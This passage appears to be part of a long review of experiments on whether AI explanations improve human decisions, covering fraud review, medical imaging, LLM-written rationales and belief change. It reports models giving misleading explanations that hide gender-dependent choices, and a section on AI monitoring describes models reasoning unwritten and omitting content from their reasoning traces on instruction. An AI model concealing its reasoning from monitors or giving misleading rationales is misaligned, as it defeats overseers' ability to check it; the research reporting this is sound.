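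| Any value in a set range, all equally likely | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) |
| Values from one random case | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) |
| Each value from a separate random case | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
| Values from cases like this one (conditional) | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) |
| Values that would change the output (counterfactual) | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) |
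| Values from cases with a chosen range of outputs | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) |

No variant reliably changed accuracy. Three clearly raised confidence, and the increase for a fourth, the last in the table, was only just statistically significant. If someone felt strongly confident in 40% of cases without an explanation, the largest odds ratio, 1.58, would raise that to 51%.

Two of the eight variants barely changed decision confidence, and for two more the increase could be due to chance, so the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is too strong.

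The experiment did not find an improvement in accuracy, but it also does not rule out effects large enough to matter to a bank. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without explanations, the interval for the conditional variant would allow anything from 73% to 85% with them.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. This concern is reasonable because a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. But they did not report whether explanations made people follow wrong scores more often, so the experiment does not show overreliance. People's accuracy did depend heavily on the model, falling as its score got further from the truth.

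Participants found the charts clearest when the software drew each missing value from a separate random case, but this did not reliably make them more confident in their decisions. They were less confident when an explanation attributed most of the prediction to a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use. None of the standard technical measures, including tests of faithfulness, was associated with greater perceived clarity or confidence.

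Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. This gave them access to real transactions, and their finding that explanations did not help does little to promote the company's product. A bigger limitation is that few professionals took part, so the results apply more to technically trained people reviewing risk cases than to experienced fraud analysts at work.

### When the model is biased

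A randomised trial in 13 US states tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Each clinician was to see two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians saw only the predictions, and the others also saw heatmaps as explanations.

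Without a model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made it slightly worse or recovered more than half of it. But even with heatmaps, clinicians using the biased model were still well below their unaided accuracy.

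This test favoured explanations in one respect, because the heatmaps for the biased predictions visibly marked regions of the X-ray that had no bearing on the diagnosis. To benefit, clinicians had to notice that the region was irrelevant, conclude that the model was unreliable rather than that it had detected something they had missed, and then set its prediction aside. They could fail at any of these steps. For example, they could easily supply their own reason for the marked region, as the data scientists did when they explained away an odd spike in a chart. Clinicians who completed all three steps still had to make the diagnosis without help.

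A smaller experiment found that an explanation can make overreliance worse. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants decided how to refer patients who might have glaucoma, an eye disease. On their own, they were right about half the time. A model with 80% accuracy improved their decisions, and adding either of two kinds of explanation didn't significantly improve them further. But when the model was wrong, participants agreed with it 92% of the time if they saw how important each feature was, compared with 77% if they saw only the prediction.

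### Who follows a wrong prediction

In an experiment on skin disease, a model's wrong predictions lowered laypeople's accuracy more than its right ones raised it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the model was right about ten of them. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the model's help. The table shows the change in percentage points for three kinds of help.

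| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the model's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same, with a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |

People seem to have followed the model slightly more with each kind of explanation, whether the model was right or wrong, and most with written explanations from a language model. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between kinds of help. Help improved accuracy overall because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a model that was less than about 63% accurate, even seeing its prediction alone would do more harm than good.

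Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming a disease from a photograph. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and help from the model raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The prediction alone helped most, but the difference between it and other kinds of help was not statistically significant. Heatmaps made the doctors slightly but statistically significantly more confident, while the prediction alone did not.

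Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Xu explained to Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the model against it, whereas a layperson uses the model's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, and 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the model more than the doctors did. But the doctors were right only one time in nine without help, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A task on which doctors usually succeed alone would test their resistance better, and on the chest X-ray cases, where clinicians started at 73%, a biased model lowered their accuracy considerably.

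The laypeople who failed on both of the images that the model got wrong had also been less accurate before they saw its advice (65.8%, against 72.5% for the other laypeople). Xu and colleagues infer that weaker performers defer more. Part of the difference follows from how they defined the groups, because a less skilled person is more likely to get two difficult images wrong even without deferring to the model.

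### Mazes, where explanations reduced overreliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people choose how much effort to spend checking a model. In its five studies, a total of 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted route through the maze.

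In easy mazes, people who saw explanations followed the model's wrong answers as often as people who saw only its predictions. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations followed wrong answers less often. The benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to check. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people were able to check the answers but had been saving effort.

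How much the highlighted route helps depends on how hard the maze is. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and each mistake wastes ten minutes. Trusting it without checking then loses two minutes on average, while checking its answer by tracing the route takes one minute. If the maze also takes one minute to solve, the route saves no time. If the maze takes eight minutes, a person without the route will be tempted to trust the AI and risk the average two-minute loss, but a person with the route can check the answer in one minute.

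Vasconcelos and colleagues think this explains many earlier disappointing results. In two earlier experiments, for example, the explanations didn't make checking the AI much easier than doing the task. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In the other, they estimated the calories in a meal, and checking the AI's list of ingredients took about as much work as making their own estimate.

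Mazes are an unusually good case for explanations, however, because anyone can trace a route and be certain that it works. A loan officer looking at a bar chart cannot be as certain that an applicant will repay.

### Brain scans and skin cancer

Some medical trials have found benefits. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees to look for bleeding inside the skull. Each participant read the same 50 head scans in three sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and markings on the scan. The order was random. Marked predictions reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed a bleed.

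*The Lancet Digital Health* later published the trial, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives some of its figures. When the AI was right and its prediction came with markings, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). This figure compares explained advice with no advice, and only in cases where the advice was correct, so it cannot show how much the markings added to the prediction or how they affected diagnoses when the AI was wrong. The readers were more confident with correct, marked predictions than without AI, but they did not read the scans significantly faster.

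Gaube and colleagues also found that rejecting correct advice reduced accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did. This depends partly on how often the AI is right. In this trial it was right 80% of the time, so a reader of 50 scans gets 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones. Rejecting 15% of the correct predictions produces six errors, while accepting half of the wrong ones produces five. With a less accurate model, overreliance could easily be the larger problem. So an explanation that makes people more willing to follow a model can help in one hospital but do harm in another where the model is less accurate.

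*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compares predictions alone with predictions plus explanations, which the odds ratio for the brain scans does not. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with a model's predictions in one phase and with predictions and explanations in another. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without melanoma, was 79.9% without explanations and 82.7% with them. The gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

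*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), an earlier test of a similar system, found that explanations significantly raised clinicians' confidence and their trust in the system compared with a conventional AI. Their accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. The two studies' results are compatible if explanations have a small effect on accuracy that some trials are too small to detect. They also show that explanations can raise confidence more readily than accuracy.

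### Does an explanation have to make the answer easy to check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. It compares good explanations to certificates in computer science, which make an answer quick to check. For example, it can take an extremely long time to find a way to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring quickly by looking at each connection once. A highlighted route through a maze is similarly quick to check.

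On this view, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A route to the exit proves that a maze has a solution, even if the AI found its answer another way. But a perfectly faithful list of a model's reasons may not let the reader tell whether the conclusion is true. Fok and Weld limit the claim to people who decide individual cases with a model's advice, and they accept that faithful explanations can help engineers find faults in a model.

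Their evidence is a table of 29 experimental tasks from earlier research. A task counted as a success if the person and the AI together did better than either alone, a result called complementary performance.

| | Together better than either alone | Not better | Unclear what the explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification (5 tasks) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not (24 tasks) | 0 | 21 | 3 |

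In the three unclear cases, people working with the AI also did better than either people or the AI alone when they saw its predictions and confidence without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available. Four of the five successes were question-answering tasks and the fifth was the maze, so the tasks may have had more in common than explanations that people could verify. A stricter test would have people rate how easily they can check an explanation before anyone measures its effect on decisions.

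Later results partly test the rule. It correctly predicts that Shapley charts would not make fraud reviewers more accurate, because a large bar for an unusual payment does not establish whether the payment is fraudulent. It also fits the glaucoma and chest X-ray results. A heatmap over part of a lung shows a clinician where to look, but the clinician still has to decide what the shadow there means.

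The brain-scan trial fits Fok and Weld's account if verification comes in degrees, as they say it does. A radiologist can check a marked spot for a bleed faster than search the whole scan. The marking makes it easier to confirm a bleed than to rule one out, because finding no bleed at that spot does not prove that the rest of the brain is healthy. Likewise, a route in the maze that runs into a wall does not prove that there is no other way out. This asymmetry would explain why the markings helped most on difficult scans that did show a bleed.

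Other results suggest that explanations can improve decisions as well as confidence. The melanoma explanations produced a small gain, even though no visible feature of a mole settles whether it is cancerous. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In a second experiment, in which people judged whether texts were positive or negative, explanations hardly helped. To account for the difference, the paper argues that explanations improve decisions when they supply useful information that people have not already taken from the case and the prediction. That information can be an answer that people can check, but a hint that makes one answer more likely can also be enough.

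Researchers disagree partly because they use different standards of success. An explanation can make people more accurate than they were with only the prediction, but still less accurate than the model alone. Fok and Weld would count this as a failure, as would a company that could fully automate the decision. But a hospital that requires a doctor to make the final diagnosis would still welcome the improvement.

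Explanations have often been associated with poor results by the stricter standard, which compares a person and an AI working together with the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. When people saw explanations but weren't told whether their answers were right, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they were also given the correct answers afterwards, it did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero.

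One possible reason is that feedback shows people when to trust the model, which an explanation of a single case cannot do. The evidence is only a correlation. Ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people who received it with otherwise similar people who did not. Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

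## Do explanations written by language models mislead in the same way?

A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain its answers in sentences. People can read these explanations without training in charts, and the sentences can express things that an attribution can't, such as a rule or a principle. SHAP calculates its numbers from the model's outputs, but a language model generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment. Nothing in this process ensures that the reasons match the calculation behind the answer.

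Suppose a bank's language model recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's unstable income as the reason. The income is in fact unstable, and that is a plausible ground for refusal, but the recommendation may still have depended on the applicant's postcode. The loan officer can't tell this from the explanation, but could test it by running the model again with a different postcode.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, becomes part of the input for the answer and so can influence it. A rationale written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Sometimes a language model writes reasons for a different model's output. Unless it has an attribution to put into words, it can only guess how the other model reached that output.

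### Reasons for either answer

A language model can generate an argument for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) used explanations of true and false news headlines generated by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had the model complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". For each of 28 headlines, they kept one explanation supporting the right verdict and one supporting the wrong verdict, which they called deceptive.

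In the experiment, 589 Americans rated how true 20 headlines were, from 1 to 5. After each rating they saw an AI verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their answer. About half saw only the verdicts, and the others also saw GPT-3's reasons for them. Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and adding the reasons raised it by a further 0.3. Wrong verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and adding the reasons lowered it further.

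Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and part of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who rightly gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without reasons avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence that the reasons themselves misled people.

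Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. Suppose a false headline reads "City bans bicycles". The explanation "True, because the council voted for a ban" is logically valid, although the vote is invented. "True, because cycling accidents have risen" is invalid, since accidents can rise without a ban. Invalid explanations persuaded people less than valid ones when the headline was false, but validity made no significant difference when the headline was true and the deceptive explanation called it false.

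Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This could help with some false headlines, but when a valid argument rests on an invented fact, the reader has to check the fact elsewhere. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

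Researchers can also misjudge explanations written by language models. An earlier version of the work, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also used trivia. It lists the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. GPT-3 explained that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash, and the paper labels this explanation deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, so the explanation labelled honest, about matte black paint, is false. The results for headlines do not depend on this item.

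### More agreement without more accuracy

People don't ordinarily ask a language model to defend a wrong answer, but it will usually give reasons for whatever answer it has produced. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that research on narrative explanations still focuses on trust and reliance, and little of it measures whether people make better decisions. It also cites a finding that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see an explanation.

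One study measured evaluators' decisions on real submissions to a global social impact challenge. The evaluators screened submissions without help, with a language model's recommendations, or with the same recommendations plus written explanations. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding explanations did not improve their decisions, but made them more likely to follow the advice and less likely to challenge it when it was wrong.

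So far this resembles the results for attributions, which raised fraud reviewers' confidence but not their accuracy. Readers can also question a language model, but its replies may not help them find errors. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check GPT-4's answers while solving a problem. The harder they challenged an answer, the more intense GPT-4's arguments for it became. Replies in the same chat are also generated text, so they are not an independent check.

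### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Written explanations have also produced one of the largest improvements in this field, reported in *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes three experiments, two with visual puzzles and one with verbal logic.

In the first, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in three-by-three grids of shapes. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw either a heatmap or a written explanation, and could revise their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation. These figures combine heatmaps and text, so they don't show the effect of the text alone.

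The second experiment gave different kinds of help to separate groups of 20 people. The third did the same with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In both, the AI was right on six questions out of ten. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they chose the correct answer when it was wrong.

| Task and help | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
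|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: AI's answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw a written explanation recovered from the AI's errors less than half as often as people who saw probabilities. The first version of the paper concluded that explanations substantially suppress recovery, and reported a significant difference in recovery between conditions (p < 0.001). But it gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably by mistake, so the reported significance is in doubt. Cohen and colleagues later retitled the paper *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted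 Decision-Making*, dropping the phrase "persuasion paradox".

Each group had 20 people, and each person saw four wrong AI answers, so the two recovery rates correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The gap is large, but a few unusually trusting or sceptical people could account for much of it. The experiment therefore gives some reason to suspect, but does not establish, that explanations hide errors in visual puzzles. Explanations did not lower accuracy. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 53.5% of the time, slightly less often than those who also saw a written explanation.

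The result is clearer in the LSAT experiment, where people who saw the AI's written explanations were more accurate than every other group and more accurate than the AI itself. They agreed with it more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much the advice helped overall.

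An argument for a wrong answer can help people find the right one. Cohen and colleagues think this is because written reasons suit a verbal task, whereas in a puzzle people have to translate sentences back into shapes. A related explanation is that the argument is easy to check, a property Fok and Weld consider essential. A reader can compare each step with the passage it is about, and the step that fails may point to the correct option. That would also explain why reasons did little to help the evaluators of social projects, who had no passage that settled whether a project would succeed.

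The two tasks also differed in which model gave the answers. In the first experiment, an image-processing network answered the puzzles and the language model Claude 3.7 wrote the explanations, so the explanations could not show how the network had reached its answers. A language model answered the LSAT questions, and it often gave its chosen option a very high probability whether or not that option was right, so the probabilities were of little use there. On the puzzles, the probabilities matched the AI's accuracy more closely.

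### The formats people prefer

If people benefit from reasons they can check, the layout of the reasons should matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for reasons written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Their 50 participants, recruited in university classes, read solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic or factual question-answering. Some solutions were correct, and others contained one error that the researchers had inserted. Reporting an error in a correct solution counted as a false alarm.

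| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several attempts, with the level of agreement | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

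More people preferred the plan than any other format, but it led to more than twice as many false alarms as plain steps did, and people using it found the faulty step much less often. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them check an answer.

These results come from a small sample. The plan won by 13 votes to 11. Each person checked each format only once, so there were at most 50 judgements per format, and some were of solutions with errors, which can't produce false alarms. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would match two and five false alarms in 26 correct solutions, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The gap in finding the faulty step, 95.5% against 57.1%, is harder to attribute to chance.

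The format that divides a problem into smaller ones had the most false alarms, but participants named it most often as the best for locating errors and for critical evaluation. They were partly right, since they found the faulty step 90.5% of the time with it. Its results are not strictly comparable with those for plain steps, because the researchers put errors into factual questions only for this format and the template.

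Lim and colleagues tested whether people can find a mistake in GPT-5's explanation, without treating the explanation as a record of how GPT-5 reached its answer. Being able to find mistakes is enough for a reader who only needs to know whether a sum is right, but an auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses gender needs an explanation that reflects how the model reaches its decisions.

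### Do the stated reasons predict what the model does?

Language models' written explanations are more faithful than the way models generate them might suggest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, if a model says that a patient probably has heart disease because of their age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger but otherwise identical patient.

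They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. In most pairs the two questions described real cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The model answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

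$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the share of correct predictions. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

All 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, which means 4 to 11 more correct predictions per hundred. The conclusion was the same for reasoning traces as for explanations meant for users. A model's own explanations were also more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that a model's explanations draw partly on information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

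A user can learn things from a written reason that a Shapley value often can't show, such as whether a higher income would have helped. The user can then test that claim by entering a higher income.

But some explanations were worse than none. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer, which happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was highest for the smallest models and around 7% for most of the leading ones.

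In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that the car should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the car should have driven on again under the same principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. It spared the women both times. Someone who read only the first answer would have seen a neutral rule and no sign that gender mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

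Mayne and colleagues found little evidence that models generally hide their use of protected characteristics, although this looks like fairwashing. In the questions about income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education as when they did not, and about 1.25 times as common when they differed in occupation. They were about equally common whether or not the people differed in sex, race or age. The models mostly seemed to have trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most to the task.

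These results are compatible with the experiments in which reasons failed to improve decisions, because Mayne and colleagues measured whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model, and even a perfectly predictable model can be wrong. Their observers were also language models, which process each explanation in full. Loan officers and applicants may read explanations less thoroughly, and the study doesn't show whether they would gain as much.

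### Developers who rely on the reasoning

AI developers also depend on written reasoning to supervise agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. No person could read everything these agents write, so developers commonly have a second language model read an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, to stop the agent before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended (*Technical primer*, 2026).

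This method works best when a model has to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

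*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among the models tested solved problems that would take the student about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also work out something harmful without writing it down, so a harmless-looking trace is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model's reasoning is harmless.

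Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this remains difficult over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested what models can do under explicit instructions and did not report how often they omit things in normal use. Its findings are therefore compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, who gave somewhat older models short questions and did not tell them to conceal anything.

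A day later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of the AI company Anthropic similarly wrote that people may become less able to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because more of its thinking takes place internally. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

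Anthropic's researchers are therefore also translating a model's internal activity into text. One tool for this, the Jacobian lens, converts the numbers at an intermediate stage of the model's calculation into words for the concepts they represent. Unlike a rationale, this text is calculated from the model's internal activity, but the conversion can introduce its own errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the original lens averaged in some very noisy data, which corrupted the result. Their improved version discards much of the noise and filters out spurious words. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present these results as preliminary.

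Such translations are post-hoc explanations, so developers have to test their faithfulness as they would for any other. Lindsey writes that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that directly inspects a model's internal activity.

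## What do people still believe after the explanation is gone?

An explanation of a model can also change what people believe about the world. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) describes a hypothetical loan officer whose software displays a chart showing that it relies heavily on how applicants charge their smartphones. The chart is only about the model, but the officer may conclude that charging habits reveal who repays debts, and keep judging people that way when the software is off. In the paper's example, the officer also applies the idea to a daughter's new boyfriend.

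Psychologists call a person's beliefs about how something works a mental model. A prediction alone gives the officer little reason to change their mental model, because it is a single result for the whole applicant. The officer can see that the prediction differs from their own, but not which trait caused the difference. An attribution gives each trait a number, which the officer can compare with their own opinion and remember.

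### Which borrowers to trust

In the first of two studies, 607 online participants played an investment game. For each decision, they had 10 units of money and saw ten traits of a real borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They could keep the money or invest it with the borrower. Investing returned 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

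Participants judged ten borrowers alone, then twenty new ones with help, then the original ten again without help. For help, one group saw a model's prediction of whether each borrower would repay, and the other saw the same predictions with LIME bars for the ten traits. Nobody learned during the game whether their decisions had been right.

Bauer and colleagues estimated how strongly each trait influenced people's decisions to invest. The table shows how explanations changed the strength of that influence, beyond any effect of the predictions.

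| Trait | What the LIME bars showed | Change with explanations visible | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Repayment much less likely | +240.0% | +148.6% |
| Patience | Repayment much more likely | +94.6% | +59.4% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −44.7% | No significant change |

An increase of 240% means competitiveness counted 3.4 times as much as before. The percentages are large partly because people relied mostly on agreeableness at first, so the other traits' initial weights were small.

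Predictions alone also affected decisions while people could see them, because participants followed the model and relied less on the traits. After the predictions stopped, the weight these participants gave the traits did not differ significantly from where it had started. Only the group that had seen explanations kept weighing the traits differently.

The new weights didn't improve people's decisions. In the final round, people who had seen explanations made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. The gap is smaller, about four points, when calculated from the paper's separate figures for the most competitive borrowers and the rest. The explanation group had become wary of the most competitive borrowers and invested with them 44.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the prediction-only group. But 77.4% of these borrowers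 repaid, almost the same as the 79.8% of other borrowers.

However, nearly four in five borrowers in the game repaid, so someone who invested every time would have done better than the model, which was right about 69% of the time. Any belief that made people refuse more often was likely to lower their score, though it might have raised it if most borrowers had defaulted. The study is therefore better evidence that explanations change later decisions than that they make those decisions worse.

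This could have happened even if the LIME bars were accurate. While they had help, participants often refused very competitive borrowers even though the model, using all ten traits, predicted that those borrowers would repay. Participants gave one bar more weight than the model's overall prediction, which is closer to reader bias than to a fault in the explanation.

Agreeableness is the exception in the table. People relied on it less while the bars showed that it hardly mattered, then returned to their old habit. Bauer and colleagues suspected confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports an existing belief and discount information that contradicts it. Participants already thought that competitive people were less likely to repay and patient people more likely, so the bars for those traits matched their beliefs. But those bars were also the longest, and a long bar may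 be easier to remember than one close to zero.

### What property experts learned from SHAP

The second study could test for confirmation bias more directly, because participants reported their beliefs before and after seeing explanations. The 153 participants worked in the German property industry and had almost 14 years' experience on average. They estimated asking prices per square metre for flats that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district.

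The experts first used sliders to estimate how many euros each attribute added to or subtracted from a flat's price. They then priced eight other flats, either without help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros. Finally, they set the sliders again for the original flats. Their estimates moved by an average of €166 without help, €165 with predictions alone and €299 with predictions and SHAP values. As in the first study, predictions alone had almost no effect on what people believed about the separate attributes.

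To measure how far the explanations pulled people's beliefs, Bauer and colleagues treated each later belief as a mixture:

$$\text{later belief} = a \times \text{earlier belief} + (1-a) \times \text{explanation}$$

If *a* is 0.75, an expert who thought a balcony added €200 and then saw explanations averaging €600 would end up believing it added €300. The estimated influence of the SHAP values was about 25 percentage points stronger among experts who saw them than among those who did not.

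The explanation's effect also depended on whether the expert already agreed with it. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if a balcony raised the price in both. This was true in about half the cases. The next table shows how much an expert's later figure rose for every extra €100 in the explanation.

| Expert's confidence in the earlier belief | Explanation contradicted it | Explanation confirmed it |
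|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | €30 | €47 |
| Low (1–3 out of 5) | €34 | €45 |
| High (4–5 out of 5) | €15 | €45 |

Confident experts learned about three times as much from an explanation that agreed with them as from one that didn't. Bar length can't explain this, because the experts saw numbers and the analysis accounted for the size of those numbers. For beliefs held with low confidence, the difference between agreeing and disagreeing explanations was not statistically significant.

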